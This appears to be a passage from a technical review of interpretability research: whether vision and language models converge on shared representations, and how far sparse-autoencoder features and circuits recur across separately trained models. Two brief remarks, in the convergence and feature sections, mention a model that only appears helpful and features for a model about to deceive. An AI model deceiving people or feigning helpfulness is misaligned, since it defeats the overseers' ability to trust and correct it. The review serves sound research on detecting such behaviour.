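The other team, which included the Berkeley sceptic Alexei Efros, suspected that 1,024 images were too few to test anything but broad agreement (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave*). A small collection may contain only a handful of vehicles, so any competent model will pick those as the most similar to a photograph of a car. In a large collection, a vision model can pick another car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

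The team kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, first a million image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a dataset collected from the web. They removed near-identical images and repeated captions, which would have produced easy matches. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mutual kNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among the original 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

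Any two models might agree less when they have more candidates to choose from, so the team also compared models of the same kind. With k = 1, agreement between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the Wikipedia collection grew to a million, and agreement between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Each pair comes from one model family and had similar training, which favors high agreement. But DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, also kept their agreement far better than the pairs of vision and language models did.

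Several other explanations for the drop in agreement also failed. Agreement still fell when the team chose the best layers separately for each collection size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. It also fell when they replaced the million Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions from Google's Gemini that averaged 478 words, although the scores were higher throughout. Smaller experiments with video and sound gave the same result.

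A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than expected by chance with 15 million candidates. Koepke and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant, because two networks with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number, agreement hardly changed as the collection grew. Among a million images, stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2 when the team compared the nearest 1%, but not when they compared the nearest ten.

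One of their experiments reveals a problem with the score more than with the hypothesis. Most pictures fit many captions, and vice versa. When the team gave each caption up to 12 generated images, mutual kNN with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because an image's nearest neighbours were now other images for the same caption. CKA and RSA stayed nearly constant on the same data. The models had not become less alike, so a low mutual kNN score can result from how a dataset matches pictures with text as well as from real disagreement between models.

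### Newer language models

The hopeful argument needs convergence to continue as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding 36 newer language models to 19 that Huh and colleagues had used. On the original 1,024 images, they fitted a straight line relating ability to agreement with DINOv2 in the 19 older models, then checked how well it predicted the newer ones. Their measure was

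R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors of guessing the newer models' average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if the line does worse than the simple guess.

When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −0.58 for science questions to −1.75 for school mathematics. The newer models scored better on these tests but agreed with DINOv2 less than the line predicted, and their agreement seemed to level off. The line's predictions were more accurate with two measures closer to what language models learn in training, with an R² of 0.30 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text.

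This partial success is fragile. When the team separated models trained only to predict text from models with further training, such as instruction-following, R² was negative for both groups on both measures. Splitting the models changes the average that the line is compared with, so the drop does not by itself show that the relation fails. But R² was also negative on both measures when the team replaced mutual kNN with calibrated RSA or CKA.

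A negative R² can result from a plateau in agreement as well as a decline, because a line that keeps rising will miss both. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the team did not test vision models that had improved along with the language models, and an older vision model may limit its agreement with a newer language model. The newer language models were openly released, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, rather than the strongest commercial systems. Still, this is the closest to a direct test of Huh and colleagues' forecast, and better reasoning did not reliably bring more agreement with vision models.

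### Local or merely coarse?

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the agreement that survives calibration is local. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of a varied collection. That is enough to tell whether two models group castles with castles, but not whether they agree on which castles are most alike. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived and the "global" agreement that seemed to vanish both reflect the same broad categories. Koepke and colleagues add that the short original captions limited how much agreement anyone could have found.

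Koepke and colleagues examined broad and fine structure separately on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, for which they had Gemini write captions of various lengths. Using calibrated scores throughout, they compared the agreement between vision and language models with a same-modality ceiling, which is the agreement between two good models that both receive images or both receive text. Pairs of vision models reached an RSA of about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 across families. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling on CKA, which mostly reflects the largest patterns, but only 51–58% on RSA, which uses the order of all the distances.

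Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language models, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. If missing information were the main obstacle, further detail should have narrowed it more. The team's most telling experiment kept only the largest patterns of variation in each network. With three patterns, the RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the team added the rest. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed when the team included the smaller patterns, so those patterns were not just noise. The team conclude that each kind of model represents the fine detail consistently but arranges it in its own way.

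Another result fits their account less well. Within single classes, where only fine distinctions are left, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. The share was about the same for the average positions of whole classes, where the RSA was 0.79 between vision and language models and at least 0.94 between vision models. So the two kinds of model seem to agree on some of the detail within a category, and "coarse" may be too strong a word for what they share.

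Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute is about scale. If k stays at 10 as images are added, each item's neighbourhood shrinks, so a larger collection makes the test stricter. In collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, each doubling in size cut the median agreement between vision and language models by about a third and that between different vision models by about 14%. Agreement between language models that differed only in their random starting weights fell by less than 1%. Agreement stayed nearly the same when k grew with the collection, at least for k of 10 and above.

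These measurements support Koepke and colleagues on the facts, since models of different kinds lose agreement at fine scales much faster than models of the same kind. They also show that the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 isn't evidence that the findings on 1,024 images were false. Both teams could accept that vision and language models often agree on the nearest 1% of items but rarely on the nearest one in a million. Whether that counts as convergence depends on how much detail a "shared model of reality" needs. Interpretability can require a lot of detail, because there may be only a fine difference between a model that means to help and one that only means to appear helpful.

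### Structure against geometry

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) gives another reason to object to the word "local". Mutual kNN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and checks only which items are neighbours, while CKA is global and also depends on how similar the items are. If mutual kNN keeps its trend and CKA loses it, either difference could explain it.

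To separate them, the team needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. One builds it by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any between items that are already connected. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

The six made-up photographs that illustrated the earlier scores show how this works. Network A has the positions dog 0, wolf 1, cat 3, bicycle 7, car 9 and bus 10, so its tree is a chain:

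dog – wolf – cat – bicycle – car – bus

Network B's tree has the links dog–cat, wolf–cat, dog–bicycle, bicycle–car and car–bus. Three of the five links (wolf–cat, bicycle–car and car–bus) are the same, so the score is 0.6.

You et al. calculated this score for 204 pairs of vision and language models on the usual 1,024 images, using Gröger et al.'s calibration. All 204 pairs agreed more than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more. The researchers concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole collection.

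They then made both scores stricter by giving each shared link a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the two networks agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

Lengths are measured relative to a typical large distance in each network, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for about 0.91 when τ is 1, about 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the local score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the global score to 83%, 35% and 6%. Any stricter test lowers scores, so the fall alone is weak evidence. But the relationship between model size and agreement also weakened as the test became stricter, for both scores. The team found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. They conclude that models converge on which things go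 together, at both scales, but much less on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues, writing in October, doubt the global half of this. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Four of the five links in network A's tree are of this kind, and the fifth, cat–bicycle, joins the animals to the vehicles. In real models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees had in common. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual kNN with k = 1, which would help explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between their local and global scores. The remaining links did match more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

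They also reopen the question that calibration had seemed to settle. The search for the best layers in shuffled data tends to find the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the real score. In the table of made-up numbers, the large networks' CKA of 0.60 might come from a pair of layers with a threshold of only 0.20, while the threshold of 0.45 comes from a different pair. Calibrated against its own pair's threshold, the score would be (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50, and the upward trend would return.

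Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models of increasing size. A trend of 1 means CKA always rises with model size, and a trend of −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, but their explanation is incomplete. They had predicted that Pythia would lose its trend and that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if each pair of layers was calibrated before the best was chosen, and both predictions failed. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three model sizes each. How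 the data are prepared can matter more than which score is used. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, leaving out Huh and colleagues' step of cutting off extreme activations reversed the trends of both CKA and mutual kNN.

Shi and colleagues also find that real vision and language models disagree about which things are more alike. If two networks put all distances in the same order but stretched some ranges more than others, their neighbours would match perfectly while CKA fell, which would reconcile the results. But allowing for any such stretching explained almost none of the mismatch between the models.

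### Agreement among language models

If future models still learn mainly from text, agreement between language models is more relevant than agreement between image and language models to whether today's interpretability findings will carry over to them.

Language models agreed closely with one another when Koepke and colleagues gave them the same Gemini captions for the 1,024 Wikipedia images, with RSA between models ranging from 0.92 to 0.99. On ImageNet, six language models ordered the captions within each class almost identically, scoring 0.94 to 0.98 even across families, and language models matched one another's nearest neighbours better than vision models did. Some of this agreement may come from the captions, since almost any model will represent two descriptions with many words in common similarly. On the short original captions, one pair of models from different families reached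 only 0.75.

Such agreement could come either from the world the models have in common or from their training data, because language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing. The language models that Shi and colleagues found most stable differed only in their starting weights. They had the same training text, so their similarity fits either explanation. Deciding between the two requires experiments that vary the training data, because better measures of similarity or more images cannot separate them while the models learn from the same kind of text.

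## Features shared by separately trained models

Scores such as mutual kNN and CKA compare how two networks arrange a set of inputs. Interpretability researchers usually study individual features, such as a direction that represents French text. They want to know whether a feature in one network has a counterpart in another, because only then can they reuse its label. Similar geometry does not show that a counterpart exists, so researchers have had to look for shared features directly.

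### Why the same geometry can hide different neurons

Suppose network A has one neuron that responds to recipes and another that responds to French. When both networks are given the same four texts, network B's vectors are A's rotated by 45 degrees.

| Text | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| English recipe | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| French weather report | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| French recipe | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
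| English weather report | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so mutual kNN, RSA and CKA all give a perfect score. But B's second neuron responds to both recipes and French, and its first responds positively to one and negatively to the other. Each neuron in B correlates equally strongly with both neurons in A, at 0.71 or −0.71, so neither matches one of A's neurons better than the other.

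Network B still has both features. Its recipe direction is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between its two neurons, and anyone who knows the angle can translate from A to B. Deciding which directions count as features is harder, because B's axes describe the four texts just as completely as A's do. Sparse autoencoders favour descriptions with few active features. A's axes need four non-zero numbers to describe the texts and B's need five, so this criterion favours A's. But if the collection held three French recipes and one text of each other kind, A's axes would need eight non-zero numbers and B's seven, so it would favour B's. Two dictionaries can therefore contain different features even when the geometry they describe is the same.

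### Matching single neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and compared individual neurons and groups of neurons across them. They defined convergent learning to include both kinds of agreement, where features are individually similar and where sets of features span similar low-dimensional spaces, as the two neurons of networks A and B do.

Much of the later work looked for matches between individual units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared a network that generates images with other vision models, recording where every unit was active in each of 1,600 generated pictures. Two units matched if each was among the other's five most similar units. Some groups of matching units responded to edges, others to concepts such as faces. This rule selects the most similar units available even if they are not very similar, so it needs a check on how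 many matches it would find between networks with nothing in common.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies of the language model GPT-2 trained from different random weights. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently fired on the same inputs as neurons in the other copies. As the team had expected, these neurons usually had clear interpretations, most of which fell into a small number of families. Some had identifiable effects, such as switching off attention heads (the components that move information between words) or making the next-token prediction more or less certain.

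Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, took the Rosetta search to language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They paired models of similar size from different families and used a stricter rule, under which two neurons had to be each other's single closest match. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size, so the rule does not create the result by itself. In trained networks, the number of shared neurons followed

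shared neurons = c · Nᵅ

where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant, and α lay between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared proportion drops by 60%.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as a shortage of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the r-th feature falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. A network has a limited budget for giving features clean neurons of their own. If s is how cleanly a single neuron captures a feature, the network should choose the values of s to

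maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and 0 for the rest. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the network. Larger networks therefore give more features a clean neuron, but they also hold a growing crowd of less important features in superposition. The observed α corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

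The model also predicts that shared neurons become more specialized as networks grow, and two rough measures support this. In larger language models, the shared neurons' effects on the output were concentrated on fewer tokens. In larger vision models, an AI judge found that a higher proportion of shared neurons responded to one coherent thing, while a lower proportion of the other neurons did. As an illustration, one shared neuron used to pick JavaScript out of code in several languages scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

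Universal neurons seem easier to read, partly because a neuron that carries only one feature is easier both to name and to match across networks. It doesn't mix that feature with others in a way specific to its own network. The remaining neurons may also carry shared features, but in different mixtures. The capacity model can't be used to test whether they do, because it assumes that the networks have the same features to represent.

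### Pairing the features of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders should help, since they are meant to separate the mixtures. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that dictionaries from different models may arrange their features similarly even if the features differ. They ran the same text through two models and matched each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They then compared the directions of the paired features, whereas the studies of overall geometry compared the vectors of inputs.

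Paired features from middle layers of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, scored 0.70 on SVCCA, which finds combinations of directions that correlate across two spaces. Random pairs scored 0.009. On RSA, the paired features scored only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. The paired features thus span similar spaces, but the two models are much less similar in which features lie close together. Some groups of related features matched well. SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 emotion-related features in two small Pythia models, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

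These scores describe only the pairs that survived filtering. The team kept between 10% and 30% of pairs in most comparisons, usually about 20%, but only 7% for two versions of Llama 3. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and cases in which several features had the same partner. They also required the two features in a pair to share at least one keyword among the five tokens that activated each most.

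The filter discards features without a counterpart, but it can also discard real matches. A feature for anger would be discarded if it responded most to "rage" in one model and "fury" in the other. If one model splits a feature into several narrower ones, the rule against shared partners can remove those. The team left out the punctuation features partly because they had greatly lowered the scores, so the high SVCCA values are weak evidence about whole dictionaries. The team also used little text to pair features. For the Gemma models it used 22,500 tokens, on which a feature active once in a thousand tokens would fire about 22 times. It reports, however, that other amounts of text made no drastic difference.

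### Several dictionaries for one model

A feature found in one model with no match in the other may reflect a real difference between the models or an accident of autoencoder training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the second possibility by training autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same text in the same order, varying only the autoencoders' random starting weights.

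Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched features between SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In SAEs for a layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. In SAEs for Llama 3 8B, which had about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others.

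Many of these orphans were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore lack an easily named feature that appears in another dictionary for the same layer of the same model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

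Disagreement depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalises the total strength of active features. The newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, was less consistent. A shared starting point can also inflate agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same random seed.

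Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features reappear. They matched features by decoder direction alone, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

The unstable features mattered less. Deleting stable ones hurt reconstruction and text prediction much more, even though the team deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Unstable features also responded more often to details of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations and in 11% of those for stable features.

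The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in the others, so these features were not random. The autoencoders had apparently found the same region of the space but divided it into different features. To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team notes that this shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

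Very few features were stable in autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. Checking whether a feature reappears in a second autoencoder therefore helps show whether a plausible description refers to anything the model learned.

Training a sparse autoencoder on more data makes its features more stable, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With one type of autoencoder, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so an autoencoder can reconstruct well while most of its features are still unstable. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on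 up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data agree in the limit if four conditions hold. One is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. This condition seems to fail for twenty features in a plane, and no amount of data can change that.

### One dictionary for several models

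Instead of matching separate dictionaries, one can train a single dictionary on several models at once. Lan and colleagues mention two such methods, crosscoders and universal SAEs. For models A and B, a crosscoder has the form

x_A ≈ b_A + f₁(x)d₁ᴬ + f₂(x)d₂ᴬ + …
x_B ≈ b_B + f₁(x)d₁ᴮ + f₂(x)d₂ᴮ + …

A crosscoder trained on two models, A and B, gives each feature one strength for both models and a separate direction in each. If a feature's direction in B has length zero, the feature seems to belong to A alone. A universal SAE also uses one set of feature strengths to reconstruct the activations of several models. With either method, researchers don't have to match features between models afterwards.

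However, the training objective can distort the result. Crosscoders commonly have a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, and perfect reconstruction requires a direction of length 1 in A and 0.08 in B. With squared error and a penalty weight of 0.2, the total loss is lowest when the lengths are 0.9 and 0. The feature then appears exclusive to A, although B has a weak version of it. The penalty also stays the same if the dictionary replaces one shared feature with two copies, one for each model, so a shared concept can appear as two exclusive features.

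Other pressures make the models appear to share more than they do. A dictionary holds a limited number of features, so training favors those that help reconstruct both models' activations over those that help with only one. Each shared feature must also have the same strength in both models, so training can merge two different features that usually occur together, such as one for Paris in A and one for France in B. Researchers should check whether supposedly exclusive features appear in a separate dictionary for the other model, and test what the shared features respond to in each model.

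### Features that match after a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that separately trained transformers (the usual design for language models) of the same architecture compute the same function and have the same features, apart from a rotation. The evidence comes from a tiny transformer that processes sequences of brackets and from nine copies of Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds.

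An autoencoder trained on one Pythia copy reconstructed another copy's activations very badly, in most layers worse than a constant guess. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best fitted the second copy's activations to the first's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked statistically like random ones, which fits the idea that each copy's axes are set by chance.

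This is good evidence that the copies have similar overall geometry, but reconstruction is a weak test of whether their features match. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation that only aligned the largest directions of variation might therefore restore much of the reconstruction accuracy.

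A more direct test is whether a feature fires at the same places in the text in both copies. For Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation therefore improves the match between features considerably, but much of the mismatch remains unexplained.

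One result is hard to reconcile with the proposal. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each copy, nearly all the features in the middle layers had a close counterpart before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of more than 0.9 between decoder directions. If a random rotation separated the copies, the best match among some 4,000 unrelated directions in these 512-dimensional layers would typically reach only about 0.16. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders differ, but a rotation of the whole space should rotate both. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little during training, a risk that Gemma Scope's shared seed also raises. The proposal also needs testing on larger models, and a simple rotation cannot link models of different widths.

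### Models with different designs

If architecture causes much of the similarity, features should match less well between models of different designs. Comparing transformers with state-space models such as Mamba can test this, because state-space models process text by updating a memory of fixed size, while transformers look back over the earlier words. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size.

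Gerasimov and colleagues' tools are poorly suited to deciding whether the two architectures share features. An ordinary SAE expands a layer's activations into thousands of possible features. Theirs compresses 768 dimensions to 230, and a second step looks for 512 components in the compressed version. The team describes the autoencoder as a low-rank projection that summarizes the main variation, and says it is not meant to produce a large dictionary of features with single meanings. Compression forces features to share dimensions, and two models with the same features could combine them differently. The comparison also used a GPT-2 trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, so the models may have differed in training data as well as design. Low transfer between the compressed versions is therefore weak evidence that the architectures learn different things. Wang and colleagues,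 whose work the team cites, did identify corresponding SAE features across language-model architectures.

Another method starts from a list of concepts instead of a dictionary. Wilam (2026) used it in *What, Where, and How* to study two transformers that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The list had 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam looked for neurons that were active whenever it occurred, then excluded those that also responded to its keyword elsewhere, such as inside a comment. The proportion of neurons that remained shows how far the concept has neurons of its own.

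The concepts ranked similarly in the two models, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The Python agreement may be partly due to both models having few neurons dedicated to built-in functions, which make up more than half the list. The groups of concepts differed much less in Rust, yet the agreement was just as strong. Concept-specific activity peaked in quite different layers, around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The study compared only two models, so it cannot show what caused the difference. It also did not match neurons between the models. Still, it suggests that a researcher who moves to a new model should expect to find many of the same concepts but will have to search for the right layer again.

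### How much of a dictionary has a counterpart

| Study | Comparison | Share with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | neurons in five copies of GPT-2 | 1–5% |
| Dravid and colleagues | neurons in different model families | falls as models grow |
| Lan and colleagues | SAE features in different language models | usually 10–30% after filtering, 7% for Llama |
| McCann | one SAE's features on two copies of Pythia-70m, after a rotation | 15–51%, depending on the layer |
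| Paulo and Belrose | two SAEs on the same model | 42% for Pythia 160M, 30% for Llama 3 8B |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 SAEs on GPT-2 | 52% in nearly all, 10% in almost none |

These results cannot be ranked because their matching rules differ too much. A figure of 20% between two models does not mean that they share only a fifth of their features, since two dictionaries for a single model can share fewer than half their features under a strict rule. Much of the mismatch might appear even if the models were identical, but it cannot be assumed that the models share every unmatched feature. A fair test would train several dictionaries on each model, apply the same matching rule to all of them, and measure how much lower agreement is between models than within each model.

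The evidence is clearer about which features are likely to reappear. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, stable features were active more often, contributed more and more often had meanings broader than a fragment of spelling. Olah's hope that universal features will give researchers a starting point for understanding future models is most plausible for features like these. Safety researchers may also care about rarely active features, such as one that responds only when a model is about to deceive someone. These are less likely to reappear even in a second dictionary for the same model, so failing to find one in a successor would be weak evidence that the successor lacks it.

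## Circuits shared by separately trained models

A matched feature shows that two networks represent the same property, but they may use it differently. Two language models could both have a direction for French, but one might use it to choose the next word while the other hardly uses it. Researchers compare circuits to find out whether networks compute in the same way.

### Vision circuits

Olah and colleagues wrote that supporting their universality claim for circuits would require finding corresponding features in several layers of many networks, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. Correlated neurons would not be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same photographs.

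The team had anecdotal evidence that separately trained networks contain curve detectors, but did not show that these detectors have the same weights across networks. It had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, a residual network and InceptionV1, and had worked out the InceptionV1 circuit in detail. There, each curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When the simpler detector has the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve itself, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. The pattern of weights turns with the orientation of the curve.

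*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the same series, took that step for neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. InceptionV1 mostly builds these neurons by putting a general detector of fine texture on one side and a general detector of coarse texture on the other, rather than by combining earlier neurons that already detect a contrast in a particular direction. It has fifteen of these neurons in one layer, covering different angles, and all of them draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons. Wherever one group excites a neuron, the other inhibits it.

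The researchers then split the weights behind the corresponding neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 into their two strongest factors. In each network, one factor again represented fine texture and the other coarse texture. InceptionV1 has a narrow bottleneck before this layer that might have forced the weights into such a simple form, but the pattern also appeared in networks without one. The detectors were between 29% and 33% of the way through each network compared. This is good evidence that a circuit can recur across designs, but it concerns one early step in convolutional networks trained on photographs, and Olah and colleagues had already wondered whether low-level vision might be a special case.

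### Induction heads

The best-known shared circuit in language models continues repeated patterns. Suppose a model reads "Ana Ruiz met Ben. Ana" and has to predict the next word. If each word is one token, the circuit works as follows.

1. At every position, an attention head in an early layer attends to the token just before and copies its identity forward. The vector at "Ruiz" now also records that "Ana" came before it.
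2. At the final "Ana", a head in a later layer attends to positions that carry the record "preceded by Ana". Only "Ruiz" does.
3. The later head copies "Ruiz" to the final position and raises its probability as the next word.

The later head is called an induction head. It relies on what the current text has repeated rather than on facts from training, so it can work on sequences unlike anything in the training data (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). A single layer is not enough, because the vectors for "Ruiz" and the second "Ana" have no information in common until the early head has acted (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). Two layers with one head each are enough, and the 2025 paper studies the mechanism in a network trained with that structure.

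To look for induction heads in other models, researchers feed in a random sequence of tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ … twice in a row and compute

induction score = average over i of the attention from the second rᵢ to the first rᵢ₊₁

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores each head by where it attends, averaged over 1,000 random sequences and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by exploiting familiar phrases. But the score measures only where a head attends, so two heads can both score highly even if different weights produce the behaviour.

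Olsson and colleagues first found induction heads in two-layer models made only of attention heads. In small models of this kind, the heads appeared in training at about the time the models became better at using earlier text, measured by how much better they predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Removing the heads reduced this difference. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the removal test in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. Without induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

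The induction circuit also seems to form in a different architecture. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that the state-space model Mamba has an induction circuit structurally analogous to a transformer's. Mamba has no attention heads, and it writes information about a token into its memory at the next position. This is stronger evidence of convergence than finding an induction head in another transformer, although both kinds of model learn from human text, which is full of repeated names and phrases.

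A familiar circuit may explain less of a model's behaviour than its discoverers thought. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words by attending to the end of a word that spans several tokens. Models need the ordinary heads to copy nonsense, but they use the word-level heads to translate single words. When the team disabled the ordinary heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied exactly. Someone who found only the ordinary heads in a new model would therefore miss a parallel circuit.

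### Adding on a circle

Researchers can compare networks more strictly on small artificial tasks, because they can train many networks on the same task and try to explain everything each one does. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that certain small networks solve it by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, each step is 30°. The number 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°, and the network represents each by its cosine and sine:

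8 → (−0.5, −0.87)
6 → (−1, 0)

It can then combine them with two school formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, the position of 2. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c, at angle C, as cos(A + B − C). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, which leaves little room for error. A second circle, with each number 150° further round than the last, solves this problem.

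| Candidate | Score on the 30° circle | Score on the 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

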